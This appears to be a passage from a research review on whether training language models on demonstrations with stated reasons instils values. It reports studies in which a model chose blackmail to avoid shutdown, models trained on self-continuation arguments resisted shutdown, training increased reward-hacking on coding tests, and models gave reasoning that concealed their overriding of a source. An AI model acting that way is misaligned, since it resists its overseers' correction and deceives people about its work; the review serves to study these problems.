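The boxing experiment looks more like continuation. The model boxed its answers even when training had never scored it on boxing, apparently because it first wrote the rule and then followed it. Boxing also became more likely when the researchers started a model's answer with the rule themselves. In a related check on a slightly newer model, they placed the rule anywhere from the first to the fifth sentence, and the model boxed 95.6 percent of its answers. The rule therefore needn't come first, but this doesn't exclude continuation, because the final answer comes at the end and the rule could still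 precede it.

Some benefits of written reasons fit neither reading. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) examined small models trained on answers with explanations. The explanations helped more when they came after the answer, where the model can't use them to produce it. But they helped about as much with their words scrambled, which should have destroyed most of their meaning.

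*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) likewise found that models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar tasks. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training on incorrect steps with correct answers gave the highest scores for final answers. The paper hypothesizes that models learn the structure of the steps and ignore their meaning. All three works measure whether a model gets the right answer. When the goal is to teach a value, the meaning of the reason matters more directly, and in the boxing experiment the relevant rule did work much better than every filler.

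To tell which of the two readings is right for a value, researchers could train a model on reasons and then test it where it has to act without writing any. Kutasov and colleagues' examples don't include such a test. Before its new training, the model called blackmail an ethical gray area and chose it anyway. After training on the advice set, it worked through five options in writing and accepted the shutdown because the company had followed a legitimate process. These examples don't show whether it would have accepted the shutdown without first reasoning in writing.

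Even if continuation fully explains the model's behavior, training may still have instilled the value. A model meets the definition if it reliably raises the ethical considerations in new situations and then acts on them, even when that means giving something up. Its good conduct would depend, though, on writing the right reason every time.

### The same advice for different reasons

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested richer traits. For animal welfare, GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions involving animals, such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it. One version of the answer recommended moving the spider because it may have experiences that matter morally. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the answer, keeping the recommendation but replacing that reason with practical ones, such as avoiding a mess. Someone who cares only about a clean floor could have given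 the second answer, so it doesn't display concern for animals.

Researchers trained some versions of Qwen3.5-4B on 2,500 answers that justified their advice by animal welfare, and others on 2,500 answers that gave the same advice for practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, the models trained on welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals than either the original model or the models trained on practical reasons. They didn't bring animals into unrelated requests, such as one for help with software. Since both sets gave the same advice, the stated reasons must account for the difference between the trained models.

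However, the test measured expressed concern, which had appeared thousands of times in the training answers. The test did not require the model to give up anything for an animal's sake.

The method also works for values that developers don't want. Models trained on answers that argued openly for their own continued operation resisted shutdown most in simulated conversations. This comparison is less clean because the answers that expressed no first-person stake still recommended keeping the system and cited the context and unfinished work that a shutdown would lose.

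The results also depended on which model wrote the reasons. GPT-4.1's rewrites strengthened both traits more than the small model's own rewrites did, but they also damaged its other abilities more. The small model originally scored about 73 percent on graduate-level science questions. It scored 67 to 69 percent after training on its own rewrites, and 57 to 60 percent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or another outside model, Sonnet 5.

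### Fading under later training

The effects of training on demonstrations with reasons can also wear off. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had trained to accept replacement, and fine-tuned them on the model's own answers to ordinary questions. The model trained only on demonstrations with reasons lost as much as 88 percent of its improvement, while the one trained first on documents about the principles lost at most 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large.

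The order of training mattered. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 of the model's own ordinary answers into 9,963 reasoned demonstrations from the start, harmful actions stayed at 4 percent and the science score stayed near its original level. In an earlier run that added such answers only afterwards, the science score recovered, but harmful actions returned to 41 percent, close to the untrained model's rate. A low rate of misbehavior right after fine-tuning therefore isn't enough to show that a model has acquired a value.

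### When the stated reason is not the real one

Kant's prudent tradesman might tell every customer that he charges a fair price because fairness is right. If a greedy clerk talked this way and a learner believed him, the learner would expect him to be honest about coats that leak, when he would usually lie about them.

This description of the clerk is badly wrong, but a system trained on the same remarks might turn out honest, and so acquire a value that the clerk only professed. Conversely, if an honest clerk modestly said that the truth was good for business, a system trained on that remark could fail to acquire the clerk's honesty.

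De la Fuente and Conmy's experiments give this some support, because several of the stated reasons were not the real ones. Nobody had a rule about boxes in mind when solving the mathematics problems, and the researchers added that sentence afterwards. The advice about the spider was originally based on animal welfare and was only later given a practical reason. In both cases the models followed the stated reason rather than the one that had produced the behavior.

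Training on good actions can also teach bad behavior if the reasons given for them are bad. The forum post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes coding tasks in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests at any cost, kept only the honest programs, and removed the prompt before training on them. After training, cheating increased on new tasks of the same kind. Although the programs in the training set were honest, the reasoning that came with them often focused on passing the tests.

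Both readings can explain this. The reasoning may have revealed a demonstrator who cared about passing and happened not to cheat. Or, as a commenter suggested, training may have made the model's reasoning focus more on cheating, and the model may then have kept its answers consistent with that reasoning. The researchers didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed. Training on the same data often reduced cheating in other models that already cheated, so the honest programs had some influence too.

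When the demonstrators are language models, their stated reasons may leave out what drove the answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to represent a source faithfully but altered its content. In 65.1 percent of its reasoning, Claude argued that the source was misinformation before giving an unfaithful answer. A reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would see responsible reasoning and not realize that the model had changed the task. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the source. A student trained on that output would get an unfaithful answer and a reason that had little to do with it.

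The values demonstrators profess are safest to train on when the demonstrations include no situations that test them. If a clerk talks about honesty all day and then lies about a leaking coat, the model that imitates the clerk most accurately will do both.
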